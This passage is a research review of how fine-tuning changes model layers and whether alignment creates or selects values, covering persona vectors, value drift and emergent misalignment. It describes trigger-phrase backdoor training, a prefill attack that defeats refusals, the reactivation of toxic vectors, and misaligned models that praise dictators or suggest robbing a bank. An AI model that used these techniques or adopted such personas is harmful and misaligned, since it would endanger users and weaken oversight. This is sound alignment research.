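Important components therefore sometimes need to be protected from change. Fine-tuning on one task usually damaged performance on another, and the damage tended to be worse when the two tasks shared more of their important edges. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components and trained the rest, performance on the other task was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine cases they report. They didn't compare this with freezing the same number of random components, so some of the benefit may come from training fewer weights.

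Billa tested whether the layers that fine-tuning changes most are the best ones to train. With the same number of trainable weights, LoRA on those layers beat LoRA on random layers in five of six comparisons in Mamba. In BERT, LoRA on the most changed layers did worse than random placement on two of three objectives. Spreading LoRA thinly over all layers usually beat both placements, whereas concentrating it had helped in OLMo 2.

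Billa also unfroze layers one group at a time, starting from the output. For next-token prediction in Mamba, training the top two layers was enough to come within 5% of the loss from full fine-tuning. For SimCSE, neither BERT nor Mamba got that close until every layer was trainable. Activations changed mostly near the output, but the small changes in earlier layers were evidently necessary.

### Restoring, swapping and freezing layers

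Researchers can find out which changes matter by undoing some of them. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets. They then restored the original weights of a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured the test loss. For a given model, the layers whose restoration raised the loss most were similar across datasets, with average rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.87.

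These critical layers could be predicted before any fine-tuning. They tended to be the layers whose activations differed most from those of neighbouring layers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, these were layers 8 to 14 of 32, or 25% to 44% of the depth. The relation was strong in most of the chat models but weak or absent in the base version of Llama 2 7B, so the prediction may work for further tuning of a chat model but not for turning a base model into one.

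Liu and colleagues describe the critical layers as the ones that fine-tuning modifies most, but the rise in loss after restoring layers to their pretrained weights measures how much the model depends on the modification, not how large it was. Part of the rise may also come from a poor fit between the restored layers and their retrained neighbours. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), on speech language models, describes a fuller design in which, for every $n$, one hybrid takes its first $n$ layers from the pretrained model and the rest from the tuned one, and another does the reverse. If an improvement came from changes to the first half of the network, a hybrid with only that half tuned should keep most of the improvement, and the opposite hybrid should lose it.

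Freezing layers before fine-tuning gives similar evidence. Liu and colleagues trained chat models on data that taught them to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase was present. With every layer trainable, Llama 2 7B Chat gave fully harmful answers to 35% of test requests. Freezing the five layers with the most stable activations reduced this to 17.7%, and freezing five critical layers reduced it to 9%. In Phi-3 Mini, the corresponding rates were 74.3%, 51.7% and 42.7%. Freezing any five layers helped, and the choice of layers also mattered, but most of the harmful behaviour remained in Phi-3 Mini even with the critical layers frozen.

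Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 13B and saw almost no effect. On MMLU, swapping the first or last fifth lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. They interpret this as a sign that new knowledge settles in the middle layers, but the differences are too small to rank the layers. The small effect doesn't contradict the results for Llama 2, because test loss on the fine-tuning data is sensitive to what the model learned in fine-tuning, while MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining.

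The best evidence that fine-tuning makes useful changes to the middle layers comes from Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base to reason step by step in six languages, using about 10 billion tokens per language. The weight changes for different languages pointed in similar directions in the middle layers and diverged in the outer ones.

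The researchers then moved a block of middle layers from the English model into each of the others, with no further training. Before the swap, the French model averaged 72.4% on five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, compared with 75.0% for a model that answered in French but reasoned in English. The swap raised the French model's average to 74.7%, and the model still reasoned in French. The swap closed slightly more than 100% of this gap in Spanish, 89% in French, 83% in German, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese.

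All the models started from the same base, so the swap exchanged only what fine-tuning had changed. The middle layers had therefore learned something about reasoning that worked in several languages, while the outer layers kept the model reasoning in its own language. The English layers may not account for all of the improvement. On a test of school mathematics, the hybrids for French, German, Spanish and Swahili did better than both of the models they came from, which suggests that combining two separately trained models itself helped.

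### When the change happens

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, followed fine-tuning over time. Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points by linking those within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other and slowly increasing $\varepsilon$. For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four separate pieces. When $\varepsilon$ reaches 1, the points link along the sides and form a single piece with a loop. At about 1.41, they also link along the diagonals, which fills in the loop. The method records the values of $\varepsilon$ at which each piece and loop appears and disappears, and this record stays the same if the whole set rotates.

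In this study, the researchers used LoRA to train models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on conversations chosen for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They treated the activations at the last token of each prompt as points and compared the shapes these points formed at successive checkpoints. In the models with the most detailed records, the shapes changed fastest between steps 5 and 20 of a 300- or 400-step run. The effects of the three kinds of training data were statistically indistinguishable at that stage and clearly differed only later.

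A burst of change at the start is expected when a model is first trained on a new kind of text, and simpler measures, such as the movement of the average activation, also showed it. The loops kept changing after those measures had settled, so the method detected changes that the simpler measures did not. However, the main results come from only one layer, the fourth of five sampled, so they show when a network reorganises but not where.

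Malhotra and colleagues also found that a model can change a lot internally while the behaviour of interest barely changes. The three base models refused only about 2–3% of harmful requests throughout training. The fourth model, Phi-3 Mini, was already instruction-tuned, and its refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data.

### What late change implies about the middle

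In ordinary training, fine-tuning mostly changes the activations of late layers, at least in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. But changes to earlier layers may cause this. Suppose a middle layer's activation for some request is (10, 0.1), where the second number measures how dangerous the request seems. A later layer multiplies that number by 20 and adds the result to it, which gives (10, 2.1). If fine-tuning changes only the middle layer, so that its activation becomes (10, 0.3), the later layer produces (10, 6.3) with the same weights as before. The second number has risen by 0.2 in the middle layer and by 4.2 in the later one.

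Fine-tuning changed the middle and left the later layer alone, but a layer-by-layer comparison of activations would suggest the opposite. The cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning is 0.9998 in the middle and 0.94 after the later layer. Similarly, when a single segment of OLMo 2 7B was tuned, the last 60% of the layers were frozen, so the training could affect the answers only by changing the activations those layers received.

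The high similarity in the middle layers means that most of the arrangement of texts there survives fine-tuning. This fits the earlier finding that persona vectors from early pretraining still steer a finished model. Developers therefore have some reason to expect old probes and steering vectors to keep working, but each needs a fresh test because CKA would not detect a rotation that broke them.

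We can infer much less about values from this evidence. CKA can miss changes in smaller components, so a shift along one direction for honesty or refusal could strongly affect behaviour while barely changing the CKA score. Researchers would have to restore the middle layers of a tuned model and test its honesty or refusals to find out whether such a shift happened there. The restoration experiments described here measured only test loss and exam scores.

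## Whether alignment fine-tuning creates values or selects existing ones

Fine-tuning turns a network that will continue any text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests, yet most middle-layer activations change little. Perhaps pretraining had already supplied most of what the assistant needs.

On the creation view, alignment fine-tuning builds a value that the network lacked. On the selection view, the network learned to represent honest and dishonest speakers in pretraining, and fine-tuning only changes which of these representations it uses for the assistant's replies. Suppose a base model in effect scores a reply as 0.5 × honesty + 0.5 × flattery, because its training text contained plenty of both. Changing the coefficients to 0.9 and 0.1 would be selection, while adding a third term for a quality that no part of the base model measured would be creation.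 Both changes could lead to the same replies, so we can't tell them apart from behaviour alone.

If alignment fine-tuning selects values the base model already has, a direction found in the base model should also steer the tuned model, and suppressed behaviour should be easy to bring back. If fine-tuning creates new values, the tuned model should rely on features that the base model lacks.

The answer may also depend on what "value" means. A base model that can write both honest and dishonest characters already has the concept of honesty. A stable priority for honesty over flattery could still be new, even if fine-tuning only changes the relative weight of concepts the model already had.

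### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The selection view became prominent with *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems, and rated them as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. The model also did better than one of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

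This is good evidence about helpful formatting but much weaker evidence about values. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the assistant declining a harmful request. The tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) made the related objection that the supporting experiments mostly tested chat, where a change of style helps a lot, and that they left open whether later training improves reasoning or adds usable knowledge.

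Part of the dispute came from vague words such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity. Given a model's weights $\theta$, the complexity of a task $T$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses those weights and scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

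In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a long program without the pretrained model and a short one with it. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers built short programs and used their lengths as upper bounds. A program could contain compressed training examples, a small set of extra weights, or a prompt. The tasks covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. On some of them, programs of up to 151 kilobytes gave strong performance with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters.

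Later training still made capabilities already present in the base model much easier to elicit. Pretrained models often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while post-trained models reached the same scores with programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

A program's short length also doesn't show whether it creates values or selects existing ones. At about six bytes a word, 151 kilobytes holds some 25,000 words of plain English, enough to write out a detailed set of priorities that no character in the training text had. Such a program would rely on the model's existing concepts, but its ranking of priorities would be new.

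### Toxicity that DPO left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer network, for the behaviour that alignment had suppressed. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched the feed-forward blocks for stored vectors that pointed in the probe's direction. The clearest examples came from layers 12 to 19 and promoted insults and swearwords. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the model's toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.45 to 0.31.

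DPO lowered it further, to 0.21, but left the toxic vectors in place. Every weight matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. DPO instead changed how strongly the blocks used the toxic vectors. The coefficient that scales each vector is $\sigma(x \cdot k_i)$, where $x$ is the block's input, $k_i$ is a stored "key" and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into roughly zero.

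Suppose the key is (1, 0) and the input is (0.5, 2). Their dot product is 0.5, so the block adds half the toxic vector. If small changes in earlier layers shift the input by (−0.6, 0), the dot product becomes −0.1 and the block adds almost nothing, even though the key and the toxic vector are unchanged. Lee and colleagues found that DPO had learned this kind of offset, spread over many layers. They could also make the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors.

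The survival of the vectors is weak evidence for selection, because any fine-tuning that changed the weights so little would leave them intact. The drop in the coefficients and the easy reversal are better evidence, at least in one small model and for a behaviour that consists largely of using certain words.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026) gave the selection view a more general form. To predict text well, a network has to model the people and characters who produce it, including their goals and personalities. Marks and colleagues call these models personas. Post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished model behaves. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is new, and it resembles the Bayesian account used earlier to explain training on documents,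 in which each fine-tuning example is evidence about the speaker's character.

The best internal evidence for the view that fine-tuning selects existing values is that post-trained models reuse representations from their base models. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its post-trained version, and the Assistant Axis also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Proponents also point to behaviour that developers are unlikely to have trained deliberately. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". When given the start of a thought about its secret goal, Claude Opus 4 continued it with making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI.

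But fine-tuning may reuse fewer of the pretrained representations than it appears to. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers mostly find representations inherited from pretraining because these are easier to interpret than new ones. The earlier SAE evidence has the same weakness, because anything new would tend to fall into the part of the activations that the base model's SAE fails to reconstruct.

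The theory is also hard to refute. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, first worked out that it was, then answered "No", and then corrected itself. People don't usually talk like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. That is possible, but almost any odd behaviour could be explained this way. The theory also allows post-training to "refine" a persona, so post-training could still create a good deal that wasn't there before. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains.

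### Persona vectors from the start of pretraining to the end

A more direct test is to extract persona vectors at many points in training and see which ones work on the finished model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this at 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions to play a part, so they had it continue a text that described a character called Alex and the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet.

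The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, since the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The evil vector had close to its full effect almost from the start, while the humour vector was still weak at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. SFT weakened only the impoliteness vector's effect. DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, and reinforcement learning changed little more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and later training adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

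However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of 73 degrees. This is far above chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. But only 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the final direction (0.3² = 0.09). The rest could be noise, or other directions that also promote the trait.

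A further experiment makes the second possibility plausible. The researchers extracted the evil vector separately from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosine similarity between any two of these vectors was below 0.5, yet each vector made the model's text more evil in all three formats. Evidently many directions can promote the same trait, so a vector's success on the finished model doesn't prove that one representation persisted throughout training.

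The effects were also modest, although the added vectors were large. For evil, the researchers added a vector half as long as the average activation. When this vector came from character descriptions, it raised the finished base model's average evil score from under 2 to about 14 out of 100, and the text scored only 56 out of 100 for coherence. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the trait, so the vector's direction mattered.

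DPO may have weakened an existing representation, as in GPT-2, or built something new that opposes it. The result fits both explanations because the researchers measured how much a vector raises a trait, and a smaller rise means that the tuned model responds less to the same vector. In a second model, Apertus 8B, later training suppressed most traits less than in Olmo 3, but evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

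This experiment also cannot show that personas form in the middle layers, because the researchers chose the steering layers in advance from earlier findings and did not compare them with other layers. They used layer 16 of 32 for three traits and layer 20 for humour.

### Which stage sets the values a model expresses

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found the largest suppression at DPO, whereas Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that most of the change in values happens during SFT. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probability of each stance, and drift as the change in those probabilities between two checkpoints.

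The experiments used base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points. The shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, but the models learned the most common stance in each. Of the relevant answers, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

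Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO (reinforcement learning against a reward model), DPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference model), using two standard preference datasets. On most comparisons the changes were small, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ more in style and length than in the values they express. But on climate change, SimPO raised support by 27 points and PPO raised it by 20, so their report of minimal or no drift is somewhat too strong.

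To test this, the researchers took 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets and had another model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalises any departure from the SFT model, and weakening that penalty allowed more drift. When the opposing answers were marked as preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, so the stance learned in SFT still limited the change.

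This may explain the disagreement with the persona study. Preference data that contrasts harmful with harmless answers could suppress an evil persona without changing opinions on immigration. Nobody has tested this by measuring how much the preferred and rejected answers differ on each trait in the two kinds of preference data.

There is similar evidence from much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports applying only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models performed very similarly to the released ones on tests of moral dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

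Google DeepMind's companion post *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that filtering out examples of bad traits often works surprisingly badly. The traits it examines include negative emotion and blackmail in a contrived test. If SFT simply installed whatever its examples displayed, removing the bad examples should remove the bad traits. The finding fits selection, since examples without a given trait could still point to a character who has it, but the post considers seven possible explanations.

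All these results concern model behaviour. A quick shift towards neutral answers on immigration could mean that fine-tuning selected a cautious character, or just that the model is imitating an older chatbot's hedging style.

### Six algorithms, different internal changes

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared the internal effects of six preference algorithms: PPO, DPO, SimPO, GRPO, KTO (which learns from single answers labelled good or bad) and ORPO (which adds a preference penalty to ordinary SFT). They applied each to Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B, using LoRA on the attention matrices and versions of UltraFeedback, one of the two standard datasets Bhatia and colleagues used.

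At each layer, researchers subtracted the activation for the rejected answer from the activation at the last token of the preferred one, then trained a linear probe to distinguish this difference from its negative. The probes were generally most accurate in the early-middle or middle-late layers.

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read, and KTO worked best. PPO and SimPO had little effect. DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read in Llama and Qwen. A crosscoder comparison linked this decline to rotated features under DPO and weakened features under ORPO.

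The ORPO result partly reflects damage to the models. Llama's average score on a chat benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, and Qwen's fell from 7.35 to 5.41. The DPO result is more interesting because both models' scores rose slightly while the probes became less accurate. A preference can thus become harder for a probe to read without visible harm to the model's answers, and a developer who relied on probe accuracy would misjudge the training.

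The two studies' results agree fairly well on the three methods that both tested. PPO had little effect on stances or readability, while DPO had the largest effect on stances and clearly changed the internal geometry of two models. SimPO changed stances moderately but hardly affected readability. The studies used different models and data, so their agreement is only suggestive.

The comparison can't show whether fine-tuning first creates preferences or selects existing ones, because all three "base" models were already instruction-tuned. The probe also predicts which answer raters liked, which depends on accuracy, tone and length as well as anything that might count as a value. The evidence from SAEs is weaker still, since the researchers trained them on only 200,000 tokens.

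### Elasticity and faster realignment

If alignment only selects among existing characters, further training might easily select a different one. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this tendency as elasticity. A pretrained model resists moving away from its original distribution of text, and an aligned model rebounds towards that distribution under further fine-tuning. In their experiments, performance on the aligned behaviour fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was near its pretrained state. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

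Their theory treats a model as a compressor of its training data. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

$$|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta D_{\text{pre}} \;\propto\; |\mathcal{D}_{\text{align}}|\,\Delta D_{\text{align}}$$

Here $\Delta D$ is the increase in divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the disturbance should damage the fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. However, the theorem assumes that a single model compresses all the datasets at once. In practice, alignment training comes last, which could make its effects more or less durable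 in ways that don't depend on dataset size.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a different account from the equations for a single training step. They split the change in a model's rate of aligned answers into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's own current distribution. In the simplest case the rebound force is

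$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^+\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^+_i)^2 + \pi^-\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^-_i)^2$$

where $\pi^+$ is the probability of an aligned answer, $\pi^-$ that of a misaligned one, and $\tilde{\pi}^+_i$ and $\tilde{\pi}^-_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ within each kind. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time and always opens a refusal with the same token, while its harmful answers open with any of four tokens equally often. The force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.875, a strong pull away from refusal. If refusals could open with any of ten tokens equally often, the force would be only −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.065. Varied alignment data should therefore make alignment last longer, and controlled experiments with data of different diversity were consistent with this.

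In this account, the rebound works in both directions, so a strongly misaligned model is also easy to realign. Huang and colleagues also found that when a model was aligned and then fine-tuned until its safe behaviour weakened, it relearned that behaviour faster than it had first learned it. They call this rehearsal priming and found it for safety, broader misalignment and text sentiment.

These findings weaken one of the main arguments for selection, which is that toxic behaviour returns easily after alignment, suggesting that alignment never erased it. Aligned behaviour also returns easily after later training has suppressed it, and that behaviour came at least partly from fine-tuning. A quick return is therefore a sign that the network learned the behaviour at some earlier stage, which need not have been pretraining.

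### Shallow in tokens is not shallow in layers

Researchers often call alignment "shallow", meaning either that fine-tuning changed only the last few layers of the network or that it changed only the first few tokens of the answer. Every token passes through every layer, so either can be true without the other. Fine-tuning might change a middle layer so that it flags a dangerous request, while only the opening words of the reply depend on the flag. Or it might change only the last layer and make harmful words less likely throughout the answer.

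Most of the evidence concerns the tokens a model produces. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the start of a response. It compares the next-token predictions of a Llama 3 chat model with those of a Llama 3.1 base model on harmful requests. The divergence was about 1.8 for the first tokens and fell to about 0.5 later. An attacker can exploit this by writing the first words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. With four such tokens, the attack succeeded 47.5% of the time.

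Bach and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, which they argue is weaker for later tokens. Another reason comes from the equations of Huang and colleagues, in which the effect of a change at any token is proportional to $\pi^+\pi^-$, the probability that the answer will turn out aligned times the probability that it won't, given the words so far. Before the first word, this product might be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Once a reply has opened with an apology and a refusal, it might be 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The outcome is nearly settled by then, so training can improve little at the later tokens.

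None of this depends on which layers changed. Ji and colleagues write that alignment methods "do not truly penetrate the model representations", which is a claim about the network's interior, but their experiments measure its behaviour. A model can also become robust deep into its answers without any change deep in the network, as the first remedy tried by Bach and colleagues shows. At every step of an answer, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. This cut the attack's success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, although it changed no weights and, for any given text, left the activations in every layer unchanged.

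## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The tuned model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites their finding that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

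Fine-tuning the model on code also changed its answers about dictators, which the training examples didn't mention. This is hard to explain under any account of how training shapes a network. The change must have spread from code to politics through something the two share inside the model.

### Why a general change may be the cheapest

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss because it makes thousands of bad answers more likely at once, but the model also takes on the character's other habits.

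Suppose the score of a bad medical answer is 3a + b, where a is the strength of a general "bad adviser" direction and b is the strength of a feature specific to medicine. Both start at zero, and training has to raise the score by 10. The smallest change that does this is a = 3 and b = 1. Now suppose the score of a bad financial answer is 3a + c, where c is the strength of a feature specific to finance. That score rises by 9, even though c hasn't changed and the training data contained no financial advice. It rises this much because the general direction affects the answer three times as strongly as the medical feature does. If both had the same effect, the financial score would rise half as much as the medical one.

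The Bayesian account of training on documents predicts something similar, because insecure code is evidence of a malicious author unless the author wrote it for a security lesson.

Misalignment could instead spread without a character. If superposition makes the directions for harmful concepts overlap, training on one concept could also shift its neighbours. Nadaf attributes a version of this view to Minegishi and colleagues. Since misalignment would spread under either explanation, distinguishing them requires testing whether a character-like direction exists before fine-tuning and whether the spread depends on it.

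### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues showed that the effect extends beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also misaligned o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that this training drew on something already in the model.

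To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran 44 test prompts through the chat model before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

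The strongest feature, called the toxic persona feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in this feature also distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the subjects tested.

But a single direction doesn't fully explain the bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature.

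Fine-tuning also weakened other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) found that several of the features that weakened most were linked to explaining and giving advice. Restoring one of them reduced misalignment to below 1% in every fine-tuned model. Subtracting such features from the original model often had little effect, so their loss alone doesn't seem to produce a malicious character.

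The representation of honesty also seems to survive narrow fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method, and made the model more honest on a separate test than it had been before fine-tuning. The paper concludes that misalignment did not rotate the honesty direction. The old direction clearly still works, but the conclusion is slightly too strong because several different directions can promote the same trait.

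### Shared directions in separately tuned models

If bad examples strengthen a character that the model already has, different bad datasets should shift activations in the same direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025, summarised by Nadaf). They fine-tuned copies of one model on different datasets and, at each layer, subtracted the mean activation for aligned answers from the mean for misaligned ones. The directions from different copies had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

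The direction was found at layer 24, halfway through the network. Removing it from every layer reduced one model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it only at layer 24 reduced the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction also eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models tuned on other data. However, the direction was derived from models that were already misaligned, so the result can't show that it existed before fine-tuning.

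Nadaf therefore extracted directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference for each of four subjects. The four sets overlapped by 0.51, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets would score 0.0008.

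Removing these directions from the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48 throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the same directions that had eliminated misalignment when removed made the original model give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same length produced none.

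This is the best evidence that the relevant directions exist before the bad fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that they are specific to broad misalignment, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Removing the directions may have left it unable to play any bad character. However, reducing misalignment does not always remove the narrowly trained behaviour. Nadaf cites a study by Drake and Eberstadt in which a similar intervention reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% and preserved the narrow coding skill.

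Removing Nadaf's directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. It's also unclear whether pretraining or alignment training created these directions, because the starting model was already a chat model.

### The same attention heads

Two fine-tuned models can have similar misalignment directions but compute them in different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. They found a misalignment direction for each copy at 67% of the model's depth. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the tuned model into the original and measured how far the activation moved in that direction.

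Three of the 368 heads in earlier layers were in the top five for every copy: L21.h01, L21.h04 and L18.h03. The paper numbers layers and heads from zero, so layers 21 and 18 are at 61% and 53% of the network's depth. If the top-five lists were random, the expected number of heads on all three lists would be about 0.001. But some agreement was likely, because the copies share the same original weights and the researchers derived all three directions from answers written by the medical model.

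Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each tuned copy's top five heads with those of the original model as the copy wrote its answers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads matter, though more in the financial and sports models than in the medical one. All the figures come from only nine prompts. Each figure in the first two columns is based on 144 answers, and each figure in the third is an average over ten random sets of heads. Each dataset had only one training run.

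To test whether the three shared heads do the same job in each copy, the researchers moved the heads' outputs from one copy to another. They measured how far the transferred outputs restored the heads' usual effect on the model's preference for fixed misaligned answers, where a score of 1 means they worked as well as the model's own. Five of the six transfers scored between 0.83 and 1.19, but moving the medical model's outputs into the financial model scored only 0.59. The heads therefore do much the same job on fixed answers, though not an identical one. The researchers did not test transfers on freely written answers.

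That role may not be specific to misalignment. In Qwen2.5-7B, Izawa and colleagues found three heads that contributed to evil, humour and helplessness alike. The heads in the smaller model may also contribute to character traits in general, but the experiments on harmful advice couldn't show whether they do.

### Predicting misalignment from earlier activations

A misaligned model answers some questions badly and others well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to use the activations each question produced before fine-tuning to predict which questions a model would answer badly afterwards. They used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and tested their predictions on 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harm. The predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation in how harmless the answers were after fine-tuning.

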